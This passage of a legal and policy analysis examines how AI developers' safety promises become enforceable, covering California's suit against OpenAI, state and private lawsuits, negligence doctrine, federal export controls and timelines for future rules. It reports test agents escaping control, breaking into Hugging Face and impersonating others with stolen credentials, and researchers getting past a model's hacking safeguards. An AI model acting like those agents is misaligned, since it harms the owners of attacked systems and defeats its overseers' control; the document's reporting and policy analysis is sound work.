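The FTC used this law against the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the card details of more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham's privacy policy said that it protected customers' data with "industry standard practices", including firewalls and encryption. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and left parts of its network without firewalls. No statute required hotels to use particular security measures, so the FTC based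 its deception claim on the statements Wyndham had voluntarily made in its privacy policy.

In 2014 the trial judge let the FTC proceed with its deception claim against Wyndham and with a claim that the company's poor security was "unfair". An unfairness claim doesn't require a promise. The FTC has to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A federal appeals court allowed the unfairness claim in 2015, and Wyndham settled that December, so no court decided whether its policy had misled anyone. The settlement order lasts 20 years and requires annual audits based on PCI DSS, the card industry's private security standard.

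The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, but it can seek penalties from a company that violates an FTC order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order. A developer's safety promise could become enforceable in the same way, with an order first and a penalty only if the developer violates that order.

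California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is quicker. A statement is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation from the start. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but one case can involve many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the UCL and a related advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

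A developer's legal exposure depends a lot on how it words its promise. "We test every model before release" describes what the company does, and it is false if the company skips a test. Reddit makes this kind of claim against Anthropic, alleging that the company said it honoured robots.txt while ignoring it. A promise to pause is harder to use against a developer, because a later change of policy doesn't make an honest promise false. Anthropic's current statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in some situations would also be hard to prove false.

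It is also unclear when a safety statement is material. Wyndham's guests gave the company their card numbers, so they bore the risk if its privacy policy was wrong. A ChatGPT subscriber may not care how OpenAI isolates its experimental models, and someone whose server those models attack may never have read anything OpenAI published. Deception law protects people who rely on a company's statements, but many of the people at risk from a dangerous experiment don't rely on them.

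### California v. OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and on 16 November sued the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the part of its Civil Code that lets the state sue over a public nuisance.

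Only the deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in test environments strong enough to contain the models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI instead left out or removed safeguards during experiments, ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.

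The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy does not by itself violate the UCL, and a policy nobody outside the company has read cannot mislead the public, but the allegation could still help the state. If OpenAI told customers that it monitored its models closely while breaching its own monitoring rules, the breach would be evidence that the statement was false and that the company had reason to know it. Robots.txt has similarly served as proof of knowledge in some American lawsuits.

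*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a forum user's summary of the complaint, lists two further theories under the UCL. First, the state argues that it is unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk, a theory that would apply even to a developer that had promised nothing. Second, it argues that some of the agents' conduct was fraudulent, such as impersonating others and using stolen or false credentials. The second theory is more ambitious, because a court would have to treat the agents' deception of a computer system as a deceptive business practice by OpenAI.

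The public nuisance claim requires the state to prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The state alleges that the break-ins interfered with other people's use of their property and that OpenAI's practices put anyone with an internet-connected device at risk. California courts have read nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already on the walls of many houses, whereas much of the harm the state alleges has not happened yet. No California precedent clearly settles whether the risk of another escape is enough.

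*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta summarizing the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", whether the thing is a car or a toy. That rule is harder to apply to AI, because regulators have written detailed safety standards for cars and toys, but nobody has written a comparable one for containing experimental AI models. The judge would have to decide which safeguards are proper.

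The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the practices. The total penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the 80 or so incidents, the penalties for both defendants together would be about $400,000. Counting every customer who saw a misleading statement could make them many thousands of times larger.

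Drew Pusateri, speaking for OpenAI, objected that the state "appears to single out" the company, although all the major AI labs have identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These steps may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true.

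The lawsuit does not appear to rely on SB 53, which is missing from the laws on the complaint's first page and from Vinyas's list of the claims. That makes sense because the state had already concluded that the break-in fell below the act's reporting threshold, and the act's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's published framework. The UCL has no such limits. It also treats any business practice that breaks another law as "unlawful", so the state could try to add an SB 53 violation later if its investigation found one.

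A reader who replied to Vinyas doubted that the lawsuit would move fast enough to matter unless the state sought a preliminary injunction. The Wyndham case, which took three and a half years to settle, supports that doubt.

### Lawsuits by other states

Several other states have sued OpenAI under general laws of the same kind. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October eight more states filed separate lawsuits that share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages.

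These lawsuits mostly concern people who use ChatGPT. Boone reports that the eight states allege, among other things, that the chatbot harmed children and gave adults dangerous medical advice. In such cases the person harmed is also the customer who may have relied on OpenAI's assurances, so it is easier to argue that the assurances were material. California mainly treats the owners of the hacked systems and the wider public as the victims, so nuisance fits its lawsuit more naturally than deception.

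Some of the other states want much more specific orders than California does. Vinyas reports requests ranging from mandatory incident disclosure to a halt on evaluating or developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. If a court ordered the halt, OpenAI would have a kind of legal duty to pause that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act imposes.

### The 2025 memorandum with California

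A company can also make a safety promise directly to an official who can enforce it. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation that could raise money from investors more easily. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have sued to block the change. Each agreed not to sue in return for commitments from OpenAI, and California recorded its agreement in a memorandum of understanding.

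Three of the commitments concern safety:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and not investors' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can order changes, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
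- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.

These terms give legal weight to safety decisions that OpenAI could otherwise have left to its own management. They specify who may stop a release and which reasons count. They don't require OpenAI to run any particular test or to stop at any particular level of danger, and the committee never has to use its power. The power to halt a release would also have done little in July, when the trouble came from models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee's wider authority over development might have helped more.

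To enforce the first commitment, the Attorney General would have to prove that directors weighed investors' returns when making a safety decision. Outsiders could rarely know this without internal emails or minutes. The state's November complaint alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which is close to what the memorandum was supposed to prevent. But the complaint does not list a breach of the memorandum among its grounds. Perhaps the state first wants evidence about the directors, since a company's culture does not establish why its board made a particular decision.

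No court has yet interpreted the memorandum. Probably only the Attorney General could sue over it, because people who benefit from an agreement usually cannot enforce it unless the parties intended to give them that right. Verio faced the same problem when it tried to rely on Register.com's agreement with ICANN. A future attorney general could also ignore a breach or agree to change the terms.

### Private lawsuits

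The advocacy groups Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued five developers under the UCL on 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the suit's aim as halting further development.

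The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then cites the defendants' public warnings as evidence against them, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going very badly, and a passage in Anthropic's stock market filing about harms too large for the insurance industry to cover. The plaintiff groups argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous, have no reliable way to control them and continue anyway.

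The advocacy groups say the developers' warnings are true and use them to show that the companies understood the risk, whereas the FTC said Wyndham's statements were false. If this approach succeeds, it could discourage developers from being frank about their worries, since those who keep quiet give plaintiffs less to quote.

Standing, the right to bring a case, is the first obstacle. Until 2004 almost anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. California's voters then required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A general fear of catastrophe does not meet that requirement. The advocacy groups' best precedent is a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff time to counter one of Aetna's policies. The four groups could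 argue that they also diverted staff time to respond to the developers' conduct, but money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. They would also have to connect their losses to each of the five companies.

Plaintiffs who establish standing must then prove that developing frontier models in this way is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). California courts do not agree on one definition of "unfair" in consumer cases. The developers could also argue that the legislature has already chosen how to regulate them through SB 53, and that the UCL cannot forbid something another law clearly permits. That argument seems weak, since SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework but contains no provision allowing a developer who does so to take any risk it likes.

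The remedy is probably a bigger problem. Judges usually aim an injunction at a particular practice, and they sometimes refuse to use the UCL to settle complicated questions of economic policy. An order that froze five of the world's largest AI developers would be among the most consequential any trial court has issued. A judge who agreed with much of the complaint might still prefer a narrower order, such as one on how the companies isolate models during tests.

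An earlier private lawsuit is narrower. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyers also represent the advocacy groups, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing someone or something else to do so. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit."

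In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit decided that the user of an AI assistant, rather than its developer, had probably accessed Amazon's site. OpenAI was running the agents itself in July, so it cannot attribute their actions to an outside user. It also cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously, because a California law in force since January 2026 rules out that defence in lawsuits over harm from AI. A developer may still deny that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

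The word "knowingly" is more of a problem for the plaintiff. If OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over, as the state alleges, it is hard to say that the company knowingly broke in. The non-profit may also have to explain why it can sue over a break-in at someone else's company, since the computer crime law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

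People injured by an AI system do not have the same trouble with standing, and they can sue for negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT made her stalker's delusions worse. Her claims include negligence and failure to warn.

*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by the federal appeals court in New York, is the classic ruling on how much weight industry practice carries in a negligence case. In March 1928, the tug T.J. Hooper and a second tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs nearby had heard storm warnings by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers, and the law did not require them to carry any.

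The tugs' owner could argue that most of the industry managed without such radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected this as a complete defence. Industry practice is often a good measure of reasonable care, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held the owner liable because a radio set was cheap and reliable and would have kept the tugs in port.

Suppose an AI developer lets a new model work unsupervised without first testing whether it can escape from a sealed environment, a test all its main rivals run. The model breaks into a hospital's computers, and the resulting delay in treatment harms a patient. The patient's lawyer would use the rivals' practice as evidence that the test was feasible and that careful developers run it. This evidence is strong but not decisive, because the developer could answer that the test misses most dangerous behaviour,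 or that it used a better one.

Even if no developer ran the test, the patient could still argue under *The T.J. Hooper* that the whole industry was careless. OpenAI's reply to California, that every major lab has identified the same challenge, would therefore not be a complete defence to a negligence claim.

In a later case about a barge, in 1947, Hand put the underlying comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

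*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so skipping the test is careless. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the developer can reasonably skip the test. A tug owner in 1928 had a fair idea of how often gales sank barges, but developers have no comparable record for models that escape. Two honest experts could easily disagree about the chance by a factor of ten, which is enough to change whether skipping the test is careless.

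The patient would still have to prove that the skipped test would have prevented the harm. A victim with no injury or property damage would face another barrier. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not damaged their property. A company that lost only a week's sales after an AI-driven hack might fail for the same reason, unless a court treated the tampering with its computers as property damage.

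The custom of frontier developers is not yet clear. METR's comparison of twelve published safety frameworks would help a plaintiff show which precautions are common, but custom means what companies actually do, and the frameworks record what they say they will do. There are also so few developers that one company could alter the custom by changing its practice. As for the developer's own framework, courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what it thought was careful, but do not treat every breach of them as negligence. Otherwise, a company that set itself a higher standard than the law requires would be worse off than one that set none.

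## Can the US government make voluntary testing compulsory, or override state law?

The US government can make voluntary testing nearly compulsory, at least for a while, by using powers Congress gave it for other purposes. It pressured two developers this way in June 2026, weeks after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Overriding state law is harder because it usually takes an act of Congress, and Congress has not agreed on one.

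### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). No law required developers to sign an agreement or wait for the test results before releasing a model.

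The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second arrangement. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer.

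Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order rejects that idea, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause only prevents the government from citing that section as its authority. It doesn't promise that the government will never restrict a release, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have. Just Security, a legal website, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without plausible backing in a statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a power granted by statute.

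### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend software.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government export directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

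The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. But the public has mostly had to rely on Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in playing down the problem.

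Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to both models returned on 1 July.

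When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give the government more access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release. The promise is voluntary, but Anthropic announced it after 18 days under a restriction that only the government could lift.

The legal basis for the restriction is doubtful. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls this rule a "strained fit" for a chatbot, because a user has at most potential access to answers the model has not yet generated, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded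 in May 2025.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

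OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

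Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported the day before that the administration was lifting its restrictions. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official was probably right legally, because OpenAI had received a request and could have refused it. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. It is reasonable to suspect that this affected its answer, though the company may also have wanted a good relationship with the government for other reasons.

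Neither intervention followed the voluntary framework, which the agencies had not yet finished designing.

### Licensing in practice

Critics on the right and left call the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers need permission in practice though not in law. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument on the day of OpenAI's limited release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, made it in August. Adam Conner wrote the August article and another on the subject in October for the legal website Lawfare, so his two articles are not independent assessments.

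The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. It met the leading developers on 4 August but had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

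Of the six legal routes, this is closest to a condition of market access. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, it gives officials a great deal of authority, but outsiders cannot judge how precise the rules are, and the government denies that there is any obligation.

An export control is much faster than legislation or litigation. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. Even after the governor signed SB 53, it took three months to come into effect, and California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in. An export control is also easy to reverse. The department ended this one without a vote or a hearing, and it can impose a new one just as quickly.

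Companies have fewer ways to challenge federal demands than state ones. A developer accused of breaking SB 53 can defend itself in court before it pays anything, while Anthropic had to comply first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, although a company can still argue that a decision was unconstitutional or beyond the agency's powers. OpenAI had received only a request, so it had even less to appeal. The June order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials wanted more than 30 days.

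Customers had no say either. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the government and Anthropic settled the matter without notifying the businesses that depended on the models. Other developers could not tell whether the same terms would apply to them.

### Arguments for and against

Speed is the best argument for giving the executive branch this power. If testers discover a dangerous ability a few days after a release, waiting for a court or legislature could give attackers months to use it. Federal agencies may also hold classified information about hacking that state attorneys general lack. Some critics accept the basic idea. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process" that is transparent and fair.

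The order may also help a future compulsory system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable compulsory system would need a government benchmark that can detect when a model has become dangerous. The order creates one for hacking, whereas California asks each developer to choose its own thresholds.

The main danger is favouritism. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude, and the government had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export controls may have been partly another way to hurt it. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials grant early access to the Republican Party's national committee but not the Democrats'. Neither article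 proves that any decision was political, but that is hard to rule out when the criteria are secret.

An administration could also demand concessions unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that controls whether a developer can earn revenue could use that power to restrict speech. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

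*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, raises the commercial objection that restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. The delays in June were probably too short to have much of this effect. Frequent or unpredictable delays would do more harm, particularly to a small developer without regular access to the White House. Smaller laboratories have already complained about the secrecy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

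The lack of public rules is a stronger objection than the use of government power. A developer cannot prepare for a test whose pass mark it doesn't know. Anthropic regained access by fixing the one weakness in Amazon's report. Publishing the procedure and letting judges review each restriction would slow the government only a little, and the benchmark could stay classified. The Center for American Progress names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

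### Federal attempts to override state laws

The administration was trying to remove state rules on AI while tightening its own control over releases. A valid federal law can preempt a state law, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Congress had a chance to do so in July 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

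Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Bullock, a lawyer who had analysed a leaked draft, found the final version almost identical in substance and thought it raised the same legal problems. The order uses funding, agency statements and lawsuits to pressure states.

The order makes about $21 billion in federal funding conditional on states not keeping "onerous" AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. It also told the FTC to explain by 11 March when the agency's ban on deceptive practices overrides state law. The theory is that a state law forces a company to deceive people if it requires the company to alter a model's truthful answers to reduce bias. No court had tested this theory, and it would do little against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which don't require developers to change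 what their models tell users.

The Justice Department has also intervened in a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reports. That case is about bias too, so a ruling against Colorado would not necessarily affect laws about catastrophic risk, though it might encourage challenges to them.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would preempt state laws, according to show notes for the podcast Law and The Machine. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported the following month that Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bipartisan bill. It said that without progress by Congress or the agencies, removing state AI laws was "a distant goal".

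In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation at about the same time. Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and called consensus "elusive".

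Duball also reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation on AI developers' safety duties. His opposition makes preemption harder to pass, because legislators who want strong AI rules have little reason to give up state laws without getting federal ones in return.

The impasse appears to have lasted into December 2026, while California considers strengthening SB 53 and New York prepares to apply the RAISE Act. If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, the main federal controls written for frontier models would be a nonpublic framework and the unenforceable September accord.

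## Which safety practices could become enforceable next, and how soon?

Independent audits are next, because Illinois has passed a law that requires them from January 2028. A duty to report incidents during internal testing could take effect at about the same time. Requirements for outside testing before release and minimum security for model weights will probably take longer, and a legal duty to pause may never come.

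Safety frameworks took two years to become law in the United States. The table counts from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first one.

| Event | Date | Time since the first framework |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 2 years |
| SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 2 years 3 months |
| First public allegation of a breach | 10 February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
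| Florida sues OpenAI | 1 June 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
| California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in | 16 November 2026 | 3 years 2 months |

Fortune (2026) called the February allegation a possible "precedent-setting first test" of SB 53, but no court has yet fined a developer under the act. The two lawsuits rest on older laws, so they show how soon states sued a frontier developer but don't measure how soon states enforced a safety framework. The time from norm to law also depends on where the count starts, and SB 53 took only 16 months from the Seoul commitments of May 2024.

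### Why this was faster than robots.txt

Robots.txt took 25 years to gain legal force in the EU, partly because few people wanted a law for most of that time. It also applied to a huge number of websites and crawlers. By contrast, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank compares nine sets of rules, notes that only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. The same few firms commented on nearly every bill and code. As of May 2026, public estimates put only three models, from OpenAI and xAI, above SB 53's computing threshold. That is probably an undercount, since developers rarely publish how much computing power their models used and Anthropic has also written a compliance document for the act.

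Legislators also had text to copy. California modeled SB 53 on the companies' own frameworks, New York borrowed from SB 53, and Illinois then used the same "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Some of the same people were involved in both California and the EU. According to CSIS, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that California based SB 53 on.

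Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, while OpenAI lobbied against it. But by July 2026 the heads of both companies and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports.

The Hugging Face break-in happened more than nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, so it can explain California's lawsuit and the calls for a stronger law, but not why SB 53 was enacted.

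CSIS also finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that matched companies' existing practices became law. This pattern is a useful starting point for predictions, though Illinois's audit requirement is already an exception.

### Estimates for five practices

The ranges below are estimates based on a small number of cases. Each gives the time from December 2026 until a US state or federal law first lets an authority penalise a large developer for not following the practice, whatever the developer's own framework says. The ranges assume that Congress does not override state laws without replacing them. If it did, every range except perhaps the last would start again.

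| Practice | Estimate | What would shorten it | What would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents during internal testing | 1 to 2 years | Another break-in, or a California bill that takes effect at once | A dispute over how much harm makes an incident reportable |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 2 to 4 years | Serious harm from a newly released model | A shortage of qualified testers, or disagreement about what counts as a test |
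| Independent audits | About 1 year | Little, since the date is already in the law | Too few auditors, or a successful legal challenge |
| Minimum security for model weights | 3 to 6 years | A theft that becomes public | No agreed standard |
| Pausing when safeguards fall short | 5 to 10 years, if ever | A disaster, or an agreement between the United States and China | A close race between developers |

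### Reporting incidents during internal testing

California could cover many more incidents in internal testing by changing only a few lines of SB 53. The bill's July 2025 draft, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), defined incidents to include any unauthorized access to a model's weights and a loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. Legislators could restore both definitions, which are fairly precise.

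At least three companies already disclose some of these incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino, and Meta and OpenAI have made similar disclosures. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a list is complete. Hugging Face could see an attack on its own servers, but if a model broke out of its developer's test environment and went no further, nobody outside the developer would notice.

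OpenAI asked California in August to widen SB 53, and it also wants the act to require monitoring of models during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could become a "moat" protecting large developers from small ones. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but his concern would be fair if the rules spread to everyone.

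The most likely opponents are the groups that resisted SB 53 in 2025. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the July draft outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups demanded amendments.

The estimate assumes that California amends SB 53 in 2027 or 2028. New California laws normally take effect the following January, which gives a range of one to two years. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to sign the bill. New York's financial regulator might act first by writing a rule under the RAISE Act.

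### Testing by outsiders before release

Five developers have agreed to let the federal testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release, so this practice is already common at the top of the industry. But it is loosely defined, so a tester might get two months with a model whose safety filters are off, or two days with the version that customers will use.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish how long outside testers had access before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company placed on their work or on what they could disclose. This was a sensible requirement because other people can easily confirm with the tester that a test took place, but they can't judge whether it was any good without those details.

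CSIS reports that companies objected that the EU Code's rule on outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". In the United States, the nearest route to a binding rule is a state law along the lines of California's November recommendations. The federal government could act faster by threatening to keep a model off the market, as it did in June, but it could withdraw such a threat just as quickly.

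A federal law looks further away. Amodei published an outline for one in November. Its five principles include testing, audits and embedded evaluators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. When six companies signed the White House accord in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a presidential adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu).

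The range of two to four years depends on a state passing a testing law in 2027 or 2028 and then giving testers a year or two to prepare.

### Independent audits

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

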